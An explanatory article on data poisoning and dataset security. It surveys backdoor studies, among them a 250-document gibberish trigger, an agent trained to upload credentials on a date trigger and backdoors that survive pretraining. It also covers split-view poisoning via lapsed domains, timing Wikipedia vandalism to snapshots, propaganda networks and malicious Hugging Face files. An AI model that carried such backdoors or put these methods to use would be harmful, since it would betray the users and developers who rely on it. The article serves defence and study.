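# Finding poisoned and faulty data before it reaches deployed AI systems

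## What can go wrong in a dataset and why it is hard to find

Programmers write the procedure that trains a machine-learning model, but how the model responds to an email, a photograph or a question depends mostly on the records in its *training data*. Developers then test the model on *evaluation data*, a separate collection that they keep out of training. Bad records can turn up in either collection. Those in the training data change the model's behaviour. If the evaluation data contains wrong answers, or questions that were also in the training data, the test gives a false score and misleads people about the model.

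Large language models generate text by predicting one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Developers train them in stages. The first stage, *pretraining*, uses a very large body of text, most of it copied from the public web. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions or refusing dangerous requests. Almost anyone can write a web page that ends up in pretraining data. Fine-tuning data has fewer authors, though developers often buy it from outside contractors.

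### From web page to deployed model

A record is one item in a dataset, such as a web page, a labelled image or a conversation. It goes through several steps before it affects anyone. Someone publishes it, a crawler copies it, and software strips away menus and formatting to leave plain text. Filters then discard whatever looks like spam or poor writing. The *curator*, the person or body that assembles the dataset, publishes what remains, and a developer trains a model on it. Finally, *downstream operators*, organisations that build on or run what others have made, use the model.

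*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments left under other people's web pages could end up in pretraining data. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. They then replaced the real comments with planted text in their own copies, leaving the live web untouched, and ran the copies through standard processing. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still carried them, 28.8% passed rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed a language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying the rates for all the stages suggests that about 0.13% of pages, or roughly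 one in 770, could carry a planted comment through processing.

Few of these losses happened because someone was looking for planted comments. Engineers built the filters to remove low-quality text, and pages with their original comments did only slightly better, at 7.2%, than pages with planted ones.

### Poisoned, corrupted and merely unusual records

A *poisoned record* is a training example someone has inserted or altered to change what a model learns. A *corrupted record* is wrong by accident, such as a wolf labeled "husky" or a file garbled by a faulty transfer. An *anomaly* is a record that differs markedly from the rest of the dataset, whatever the cause.

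The first two terms describe a record's history and the third describes its appearance. Much of the difficulty of detection comes from this mismatch, because software that reads a file can measure how odd its contents are but not the intent behind them. A Faroese poem in a collection of English prose is an anomaly but good data, while a competent attacker will write poisoned records that look like the records around them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection*, a short guide to the technique, lists among the technique's main limitations that there is often no firm ground truth separating a poisoned record from a legitimate but unusual one, and that a detector with many false alarms removes variety from the dataset.

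### What poisoning does to a model

Researchers have studied poisoning since a 2006 attack on software that generates signatures for computer worms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on training data mainly by the attacker's goal.

*Availability poisoning* lowers a model's accuracy across the board until nobody can use it. In an early demonstration, researchers fed a spam filter "spam" messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Such attacks tend to need a lot of poison, and they give themselves away, because ordinary measures of accuracy fall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage in small language models. They compared each poisoned model with a clean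 twin by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and found that the relative increase Δ follows a power law in the poisoned share ε of the data:

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

If the training objective varied smoothly with ε around a clean optimum, the exponent a would generally be 2, and halving the poison would quarter the damage. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples that carry much of the useful signal. The practical point for defenders is that the harm grows gradually with the share of poison, and that the shares in these experiments were larger than those in work on hidden attacks.

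*Targeted poisoning* changes the output on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. One of the few documented real cases of poisoning was targeted. Attackers submitted many near-identical variants of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, began to misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues also report that users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, and that attackers sent several mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, which gave the attackers a way to poison them.

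A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular signal, the *trigger*, is present in its input. For example, an attacker could target a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs by pasting a small yellow square onto some of the training photographs of stop signs and changing their labels to "speed limit". The classifier still learns to recognise ordinary stop signs from thousands of unaltered photographs, but it also learns to associate the square with the "speed limit" label, because only the square distinguishes the mislabelled stop signs from the others. Anyone who later puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign can make the system classify it as a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 under the name BadNets.

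A person who looked through those photographs would notice stop signs with the wrong label. In *clean-label poisoning*, that clue is missing because every record has a label that a human would call correct. For example, the attacker might put the yellow square only on photographs that really show speed-limit signs. This usually takes more poisoned records, plausibly because the ordinary content of each picture already accounts for its label, so training puts less weight on the square. Clean-label poisoning is also the more realistic threat wherever attackers can submit files but someone else labels them, as with malware.

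Testing the finished model on clean data does little against backdoors. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) explains the reason using a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a trigger of strength α and flips the labels of those points. Accuracy on clean inputs then changes only in proportion to π², so poisoning a tenth as many points changes accuracy a hundredth as much. A smaller π requires a stronger, more visible trigger, and how much stronger depends on the kind of learner. With fixed features, α must grow as π^(−1/2), so a hundredfold cut in poison requires a trigger ten times as strong. Modern networks adapt their features to the data, and in a solvable version of that case α grows only as π^(−1/4), so the same cut requires a trigger about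 three times as strong. A single neuron is far simpler than a language model, but larger networks trained on standard image datasets showed the same ordering between the two kinds of learner.

Vassilev and colleagues, citing Khaddaj and colleagues, report that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. For example, if every cow in a dataset stands on grass, a classifier will treat grass as evidence of cows, and the statistics would look the same if an attacker had arranged it. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor creates the strongest feature in the dataset. Other detectors make other assumptions, and an attacker who knows a detector's assumption can try to design an attack that violates it.

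### How few documents are enough

Until late 2025, researchers usually described how much data an attacker had to poison as a percentage of the training data. One well-known study let the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned text to reach the same percentage, and larger models therefore seemed to have some protection.

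Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They added 12 more combinations to these 12 by training the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They trained a model for each of the 24 combinations three times, with different random seeds.

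Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 already indicated visibly degraded text.

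With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was not protected by having a share about twenty times smaller. Charts that Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, published with its summary show that the smallest model had the weakest backdoor despite having the highest share of poison.

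The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English into German, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples made this backdoor succeed more than 80% of the time across the same range of clean data. The number required also depends on how the model is trained. In one series of experiments, it fell from 90 to 20 as the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model.

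The paper tests gibberish output, a low-stakes behaviour, because it can be measured without further training. It tests no model above 13 billion parameters and leaves open whether more complex or more harmful behaviours would need more poison. It also does not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages of training. In its trials, further training on clean data slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor, and fine-tuning on examples of the correct behaviour brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in one model and below 30% in another.

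*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter *agent*, a model that can run commands, to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date fell in 2026. Its 161 training runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. As in earlier work, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, but more were needed. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. Once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also fired without the trigger, which makes them easy to notice.

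*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested backdoors that fire only when several strings appear together. Here too, more complex triggers required more poisoned examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed even at 10,000 examples. A defender who already had correctly labelled examples needed about as many as the attacker to learn the trigger rule, but this is of limited use to someone who does not yet suspect a backdoor.

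A backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive later clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then put their models through three stages of clean training to make them command-line agents. The backdoor made an agent download and run the attacker's script. In the 4-billion-parameter model, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. Without the trigger the models almost never misbehaved, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models.

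That result took 0.1% of the training text, about half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, success fell to 1.4% of prompts. So a harmful backdoor that lasts has so far required far more than 250 documents, although nobody has published the equivalent test at the scale of the largest commercial models. The most effective poison was plain prose, such as a note on a software change that mentioned the rule in passing. It worked better than imitation transcripts of the bad behaviour and would be harder for a filter to pick out.

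An attacker must also get the documents into the dataset. At Graf and colleagues' estimated survival rate, an attacker posting comments would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a dataset, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Half a million documents would take nearly 400 million pages. Other routes, such as buying lapsed web domains that a dataset still points to, may be cheaper.

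### What a detector faces

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned records first and the defender can then examine them. The size of that advantage depends on the detector's *detection rate*, which is the share of bad records it flags, and its *false alarm rate*, which is the share of good records it flags by mistake.

Suppose a dataset holds 260 million documents, or roughly 260 billion tokens at a thousand tokens per document. An attacker has planted 250 of these documents. A detector catches 90% of planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones.

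- Poisoned documents flagged: 0.90 × 250 = 225
- Clean documents flagged: 0.001 × 259,999,750 ≈ 260,000

Fewer than one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need over 4,300 hours, more than two working years, to find the 225. Nor could the reviewer tell from the number of alarms that an attack had taken place. If false alarms occur independently, their total varies by chance by about 500 in either direction, more than twice the 225 that the attack adds. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false alarm rate would have to fall below one in a million.

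A curator who only wants a safe dataset can delete everything flagged without reading it. This removes 0.1% of the documents and leaves 25 poisoned ones, well below the 100 with which the attack failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The clean documents deleted will tend to be the unusual ones. If a curator can tolerate at most 100 poisoned documents and P were planted, the detection rate must be at least 1 − 100/P.

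| Poisoned documents planted | Left over at a 90% detection rate | Detection rate that leaves at most 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

Hu and colleagues write that filters need "near-perfect recall", where recall means the detection rate. On these figures, that is true if an attacker can plant thousands of documents. If the attacker plants only 250, a mediocre detector would be enough, provided that someone is willing to discard the documents it flags.

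The tolerance of 100 is the weakest part of the illustration. It comes from one kind of backdoor in pretraining, and Souly and colleagues tested no count between 100 and 250, so the real threshold could lie anywhere in that range. In their fine-tuning experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned examples were often enough. The calculation also assumes that each document is detected independently. Documents from one attacker tend to be similar, so a detector that misses the first may well miss them all. A detector that averages 90% over many attacks can catch every document in nine out of ten attacks and none in the tenth.

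## Checking where data came from and whether it has changed

A detector that judges documents by their contents raises false alarms, and in a large dataset these can outnumber the poisoned documents a thousand to one. Other checks use *provenance*, the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. A curator compares a file with an earlier copy, or asks who published it and who has handled it. These checks take little effort and some are exact, but they only show where the data came from and whether it has changed, which doesn't establish that the data is good.

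### Address lists and snapshots

Datasets of captioned images can contain billions of images. Few curators can afford to host that much data, and copyright and privacy concerns discourage them from republishing the pictures. They usually publish a list of web addresses and captions instead, and users download the pictures from the original sites. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion pictures that would fill several hundred terabytes. Text more often comes as a *snapshot*, a copy of a site or part of the web that a curator makes at intervals. Wikipedia and Common Crawl both publish snapshots.

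In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found a weakness in each arrangement. An address list fixes the address and caption but not the picture, so whoever controls the site can swap the picture after the curator has looked at it. They call this *split-view poisoning* because the curator and the later user see different things. A snapshot fixes the contents, but an attacker who knows when the curator will copy a page can vandalise it just beforehand, which they call *frontrunning*. The vandalism stays in the snapshot even if a moderator removes it from the live page minutes later.

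An attacker can carry out split-view poisoning without hacking anything, by registering domain names that lapsed when their owners stopped paying for them. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 pictures. A budget of $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05% of that dataset, and at least 0.6% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of celebrity faces. New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had already lapsed by the day it was released, and $1,000 would have bought enough of them to control 0.1% of its images.

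People were still downloading these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each, returned an error message in place of every picture, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether such small shares matter, they replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials, and a similar attack made an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found none. The closest match was a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

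Frontrunning Wikipedia depends on timing. The English edition makes its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copy the articles in order of their ID numbers, at nearly the same pace each time, so an attacker can predict when a program will reach a given article:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, t₀′ is the start of the previous one, and t′ is the time at which the previous one reached the article. An attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the article being copied, even allowing for errors in t′ and the prediction, and about 32% of reversions on Wikipedia take longer than that. Carlini and colleagues weighed the risk of editing so early that a volunteer undoes the change against the risk of editing too late, and estimated that 6.5% of articles were open to poisoning. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate considers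 only timing, ignoring bans and limits on editing speed. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. These figures are higher largely because snapshots of small Wikipedias are quicker and more regular.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a picture changes the whole code, and a good hash function makes it impractical to construct a different file with the same code. Hashes can therefore be used to counter split-view poisoning directly. The curator hashes each picture when first collecting it and publishes the code beside the picture's web address. The downloading program hashes what it receives and discards any picture whose code does not match.

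Before Carlini and colleagues alerted the curators, only two of the ten datasets they examined had such hashes, and of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Six more datasets now have hashes, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, which LAION later withdrew and reissued because of links to illegal images. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the warning, had no hashes.

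An exact hash detects every substitution, but it also flags every harmless change, such as when a site owner crops a picture, compresses it again or uploads a sharper version. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. If nearly all the changes were innocent, as the fruitless search for real attacks suggests, the check would discard about 62% of the good pictures still online. *Perceptual hashes*, which change very little when someone resizes a picture, would keep most of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture to match the perceptual hash of the original. Web pages also trigger false alarms, since a new comment or an updated date changes a page's exact hash.

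A match also proves only that the file has not changed since the curator hashed it. A picture that was already poisoned by then will pass every later hash check, so the delay between collecting and hashing matters. If COYO-700M's curators had waited until publication day to hash its pictures from the live web, they would have certified whatever the new owner of a lapsed domain was serving.

Hashes protect data only if the list that contains them is secure, because an intruder who can edit the list can replace a hash along with an address. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends *digital signatures* as a safeguard. The curator signs the dataset with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public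 key. Whoever later revises the data signs the revision. Users can then tell whose key signed each version, but a valid signature doesn't show that the curator was careful or that the key wasn't stolen.

The guidance also calls for an *append-only log*, a register that people can add to but not rewrite. In one common design, each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy of a recent hash will notice. An engineer who crops an image adds the cropped version as a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stops the run and audits the whole database. Carlini and colleagues suggest making such logs public, as the issuers of website certificates already do, so that a compromised curator can't secretly give one list to most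 users and another to a victim.

All of these methods only keep records, and they can record a false document as accurately as a true one. *Content credentials*, which bind a signed history of origin and edits to a single photograph or video, have the same limit, and the NSA guidance quotes a warning that they do not show whether the content is true. The agencies also want suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no *known* compromised data. This certification could be included in a bill of materials, but a supplier could sign it truthfully without ever having checked the data.

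### Snapshots that are harder to time

Hashes do not protect against frontrunning, because the vandalised article is part of the original snapshot. The remedy is to make attackers keep their edits in place for longer. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, attackers could not predict when a given article would be copied. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a single edit would be live for about a tenth of the day and would miss the snapshot roughly 90% of the time.

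Alternatively, Wikipedia could copy an article, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Half of all reversions come within five minutes and 90% within a day, so Carlini and colleagues estimate that the wait would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Both measures are weaker against someone who reposts the edit from new accounts or picks articles that few people watch, and neither helps if the edit looks reasonable to a moderator. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but in May 2025 the NSA and its partners still described the snapshots as happening at known times.

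### Counting independent sites

Common Crawl is harder to protect than either kind of dataset because it has no trusted original to hash, no moderators to correct it, and no limit on how much a page may legitimately change between visits. Carlini and colleagues and the NSA guidance both suggest relying on agreement between sources instead. For example, a developer might accept a caption for a picture only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one. The guidance adds that an organisation without the resources to vet web-crawled data should not use it until there is a better way to establish trust in it.

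The weakness in this rule is that sites on different domains may not be independent. News sites copy one another, and a single operator can own hundreds of domains. A rule that counts domains would accept anything such an operator repeated across them and reject a true report that only one local newspaper carried.

### Blocking sources: the Pravda network

The Pravda network is an operator of this kind. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the American Sunlight Project found the sites so awkward for human readers that their main purpose seemed to be feeding content to machines. It calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

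The simplest defence is a *blocklist* of domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, describes a data pipeline that drops domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda sites. The model's developers believed they were the first to filter training data for state propaganda in this way. A blocklist takes almost no effort to apply and seldom removes anything by mistake. But it covers only the sites that somebody has already identified, and other sites carry the same claims. For *SWARM* (2026), Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues asked trained coders to read 2,183 search results in nine languages and mark those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the marked results, because mainstream sites carried such material too.

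Judging a page by its domain's reputation fails in the same way when an outsider leaves a comment on a respectable site. Graf and colleagues propose checking individual pages and the text within them. Text-extraction software could drop comments or filter them separately. Curators could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and could compare successive crawls of a page to flag new user text. The researchers did not test how much poison these measures would catch or how much good text they would lose.

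Chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims, but that alone doesn't show that the network has changed any trained model. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time. Such stories can reach an answer through training or live search. Training works the text into the model's parameters, often months before anyone asks a question, and it stays there until someone retrains the model. Live search fetches web pages after the user asks and adds them to the model's input, so the effect ends when the search tool stops returning those pages.

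Most of the evidence on the network suggests that chatbots find its articles through live search. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that seven of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested named particular Pravda articles as their sources, and a chatbot that can name the page has most likely just retrieved it. Such citations were much rarer in a later German test. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the public broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots and the network was cited as a source in two. The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced responses about Ukraine each month, but it reached that number by multiplying a series of survey and search-trend figures, and the estimate measures exposure rather than what any model learned.

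The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested search directly. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about events that Kremlin-aligned sites had covered and mainstream outlets had not, such as the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village. Both models repeated the contested claims in about 70% of their answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of those, and Claude in 28%. The researchers then gave Claude's search tool a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results behind 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and behind one with it. However, the number of answers that agreed with the claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. A likely reason is that other sites carried the same story. The rule of counting sites also fails on such topics,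 because nearly everyone who has written about the event is repeating the same source.

None of these tests isolates the effect of training. That would require switching off the search tool and comparing a model that learned from the network's articles with an otherwise identical one that did not. Graf and colleagues ran a small experiment like this with invented propaganda about rival brands. They trained pairs of models with and without planted statements, such as that Citroën makes better cars than Renault, and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to text favouring the promoted brand. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, this rate rose from 52.5% to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the rates were 51.3% without the planted text and 53.6% with it. The larger models lost more of the effect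 than the smaller ones.

If a curator kept all 3.6 million of the Pravda network's articles from 2024, at 500 tokens each, they would supply 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of a dataset of 15 trillion. That is more than the lowest share Graf and colleagues tried. But the articles cover thousands of subjects in dozens of languages, so the share behind any one claim would be far smaller, and deduplication would remove many of the copies. The network could therefore influence a model through training, perhaps most likely on obscure subjects where little else exists to outweigh it, though no public test has demonstrated this.

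### Blocking sources: Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain announced that they wanted to damage AI models. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported the project's launch in January 2026 and quoted their view that machine intelligence threatens the human species. The project runs a web service that generates faulty text and code. Sympathetic website owners hide links to the service in their pages or set up their servers to forward crawlers' requests to it.

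In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from the service, checked 322 by hand and found defects in 68% of those. One news item was about a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros, and one program had the two branches of a conditional swapped. The material looks ordinary enough to get through existing filters. When the researchers ran the code through the steps that produced StarCoder2's public training data, 93.6% of it survived, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. That pipeline takes files from code repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the code to a repository, which another tool already automates.

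A list of hashes of known bad files would be of little use here because the service writes something new for each request. Of the responses that Zhang and colleagues collected, 98% were unique. A domain blocklist works better for now. Common Crawl captured the service's output 14 times between January and June 2026, always from the developer's own address, so blocking that address would have removed all of it. However, a site that relays the service delivers the text from a different address. Developers of AI systems would then have to find and block each such site, and either lose its legitimate pages or recheck them. Zhang and colleagues looked up one independent site of this kind in Common Crawl and found no record of it.

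They traced Poison Fountain's output into a public archive but did not show that it reached a trained model. The only activist-generated page they found in FineWeb, a finished pretraining dataset, came from a different tool, Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. There is also little reason to expect 14 documents to have an effect. The 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are all different. They are closer to availability poisoning, where the share of bad data matters, and 14 pages among billions is negligible. Commercial developers run their own crawlers and do not publish what these collect, so private datasets could contain more.

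A related campaign got a quicker result through live search. Members of a Reddit forum devoted to misleading AI had been posting that US Vice President J.D. Vance died of rabies. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI-generated results included the false claim that Vance had infected President Trump and that both were dead, as Dellinger reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (2026). Dellinger blamed the error partly on the posts and partly on the AI's poor job of combining its sources. Cleaning a training set would not have prevented the error, because the posts did not need to be in one to cause it.

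### Logging everything a model learns from

Published datasets are only part of a commercial model's training data. An employee, or an intruder in the developer's network, could add records after the filters have run. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof log of every piece of training data. The main threat it addresses is a *secret loyalty*, in which poisoned data trains a very capable model to covertly serve one person's interests. With a complete log, a company could filter everything before training. It could also keep the data, so that auditors who suspect the finished model could search the data instead of having only the model to examine.

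The hashes would take little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashing each of 260 million documents would produce about 8 gigabytes. Storing the documents, which total 260 billion tokens, would take roughly a terabyte, and the largest models learn from many times more text. Making the log complete is harder than storing it. The training program would have to refuse any record missing from the log, and the log would have to include text that models write during their own training. Forethought singles out this text as a risk, because an attacker with access to a half-trained model might be able to compute innocent-looking records that push it towards a hidden goal. Forethought suggests admitting such data only after someone has traced and vetted its origin.

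Forethought guesses that leading companies do not yet keep such logs and cannot reliably stop someone from replacing a deployed model with another. If the second guess is right, an attacker could swap in an unaudited model without touching the data. A log also would not help a company detect a poisoned web page that arrived through the normal crawl. But if the company learned a year later that a source was bad, it could use the log to look up which records came from that source and which models trained on them.

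## Scanning datasets for malware, secrets and illegal content

A scanner compares the contents of each file with a catalogue of known threats, such as virus signatures, access key formats, or hashes of illegal images, whereas a blocklist rejects everything from a known bad source. The scanner's rules are fixed, so nobody has to train a model, and a file gets the same result until someone updates the catalogue.

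Malware attacks the computer that opens the dataset, a leaked password endangers its owner, and a curator who distributes abuse images may be committing a crime. Most of these threats are not poisoning, because they are not meant to change what a model learns. But malware and leaked passwords can lead to poisoning if an intruder uses them to take over a curator's computer or account and alter the data there.

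| Scan | Input | Rule | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Data files and scripts | Does the file match known malware or call a function on a list of dangerous ones? | A warning label | Disguised code passes, and harmless code raises alarms |
| Passwords and keys | Text and program code | Does a string fit a known key format, and does the key still work? | The place and type of each key | Placeholders look like keys, and some real keys are impossible to test |
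| Known abuse images | Pictures | Is the picture's perceptual hash close to one on a list? | A match to remove and report | New or heavily edited pictures pass |
| Hidden text | Text, or the source of a web page | Does it contain invisible characters or listed phrases? | The place of each hit | Some languages and emoji need invisible characters |

### Files that run code when loaded

Python programs often save data in a format called *pickle*. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. These instructions can import and call almost any Python function, so opening the file can run whatever code its author chose. Safer formats, such as Safetensors for model parameters and CSV or Parquet for tables, hold only values.

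A scanner lists a pickle file's instructions without carrying them out and looks for dangerous functions, such as the one that passes commands to the operating system. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) extended this method to *loading scripts* on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and datasets. These are Python programs that come with datasets, and at the time they ran by default when a user loaded the data. Of the 176,386 datasets the researchers examined, 6,578 had a loading script. They searched the scripts for risky functions, traced whether private information passed from one function to another that sent it over the network, and checked the suspicious code by hand. Nine scripts were malicious, including one that stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. The same process found 91 malicious models among 705,991.

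Matching function names alone would have raised far more alarms. One common function, getattr, accounted for 91% of the risky calls in the models and scripts, and Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it. Some scanners raise such alarms as a precaution. Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, treats any code that runs on loading as unsafe, whatever its purpose. Its *4M Models Scanned* reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. Because that count can include harmless code, it is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

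Scanners also miss real attacks, and the best-documented cases involve model packages, not datasets. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that the security company ReversingLabs found after they had apparently been on the site for over eight months. Their creators had deliberately corrupted the pickle files partway through. Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so the malicious code would run before Python reached the corrupted part. Hugging Face's scanner stopped with an error and did not report the dangerous functions. Hugging Face has since improved the scanner. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes tests in which the site labeled malicious models in the Skops format "Safe" because none of its scanners could read that format.

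In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a package on Hugging Face that posed as a model from OpenAI. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the package included a script that downloaded password-stealing software to Windows computers. The script got its instructions from a public web page, so the attackers could change the malware without changing any file on Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number to make the package look trustworthy.

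### What Hugging Face scans and forbids

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository, the folder that holds a dataset or model. The antivirus program ClamAV looks for known malware, picklescan looks for executable code in pickle files, and TruffleHog looks for passwords and keys. Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan models. If a file is unsafe, the site warns users and advises the owner to remove it. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file with no label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. For example, in March 2026 a fake language model was downloadable for three days. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that each scanner had either found no issue or not yet finished, and that users had downloaded the file 108 times.

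Forbidding a risky feature is more thorough than scanning for its misuse, because it also stops attacks that nobody has seen before. Version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's dataset software, which trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* dates to July 2025, removed support for loading scripts. The change broke some legitimate datasets, including GAIA, a well-known test for AI assistants. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA would no longer load, and a maintainer replied that they had no time to convert it. Pickle would be harder to forbid because it is so widely used. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a new scanner, found pickle-based models in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

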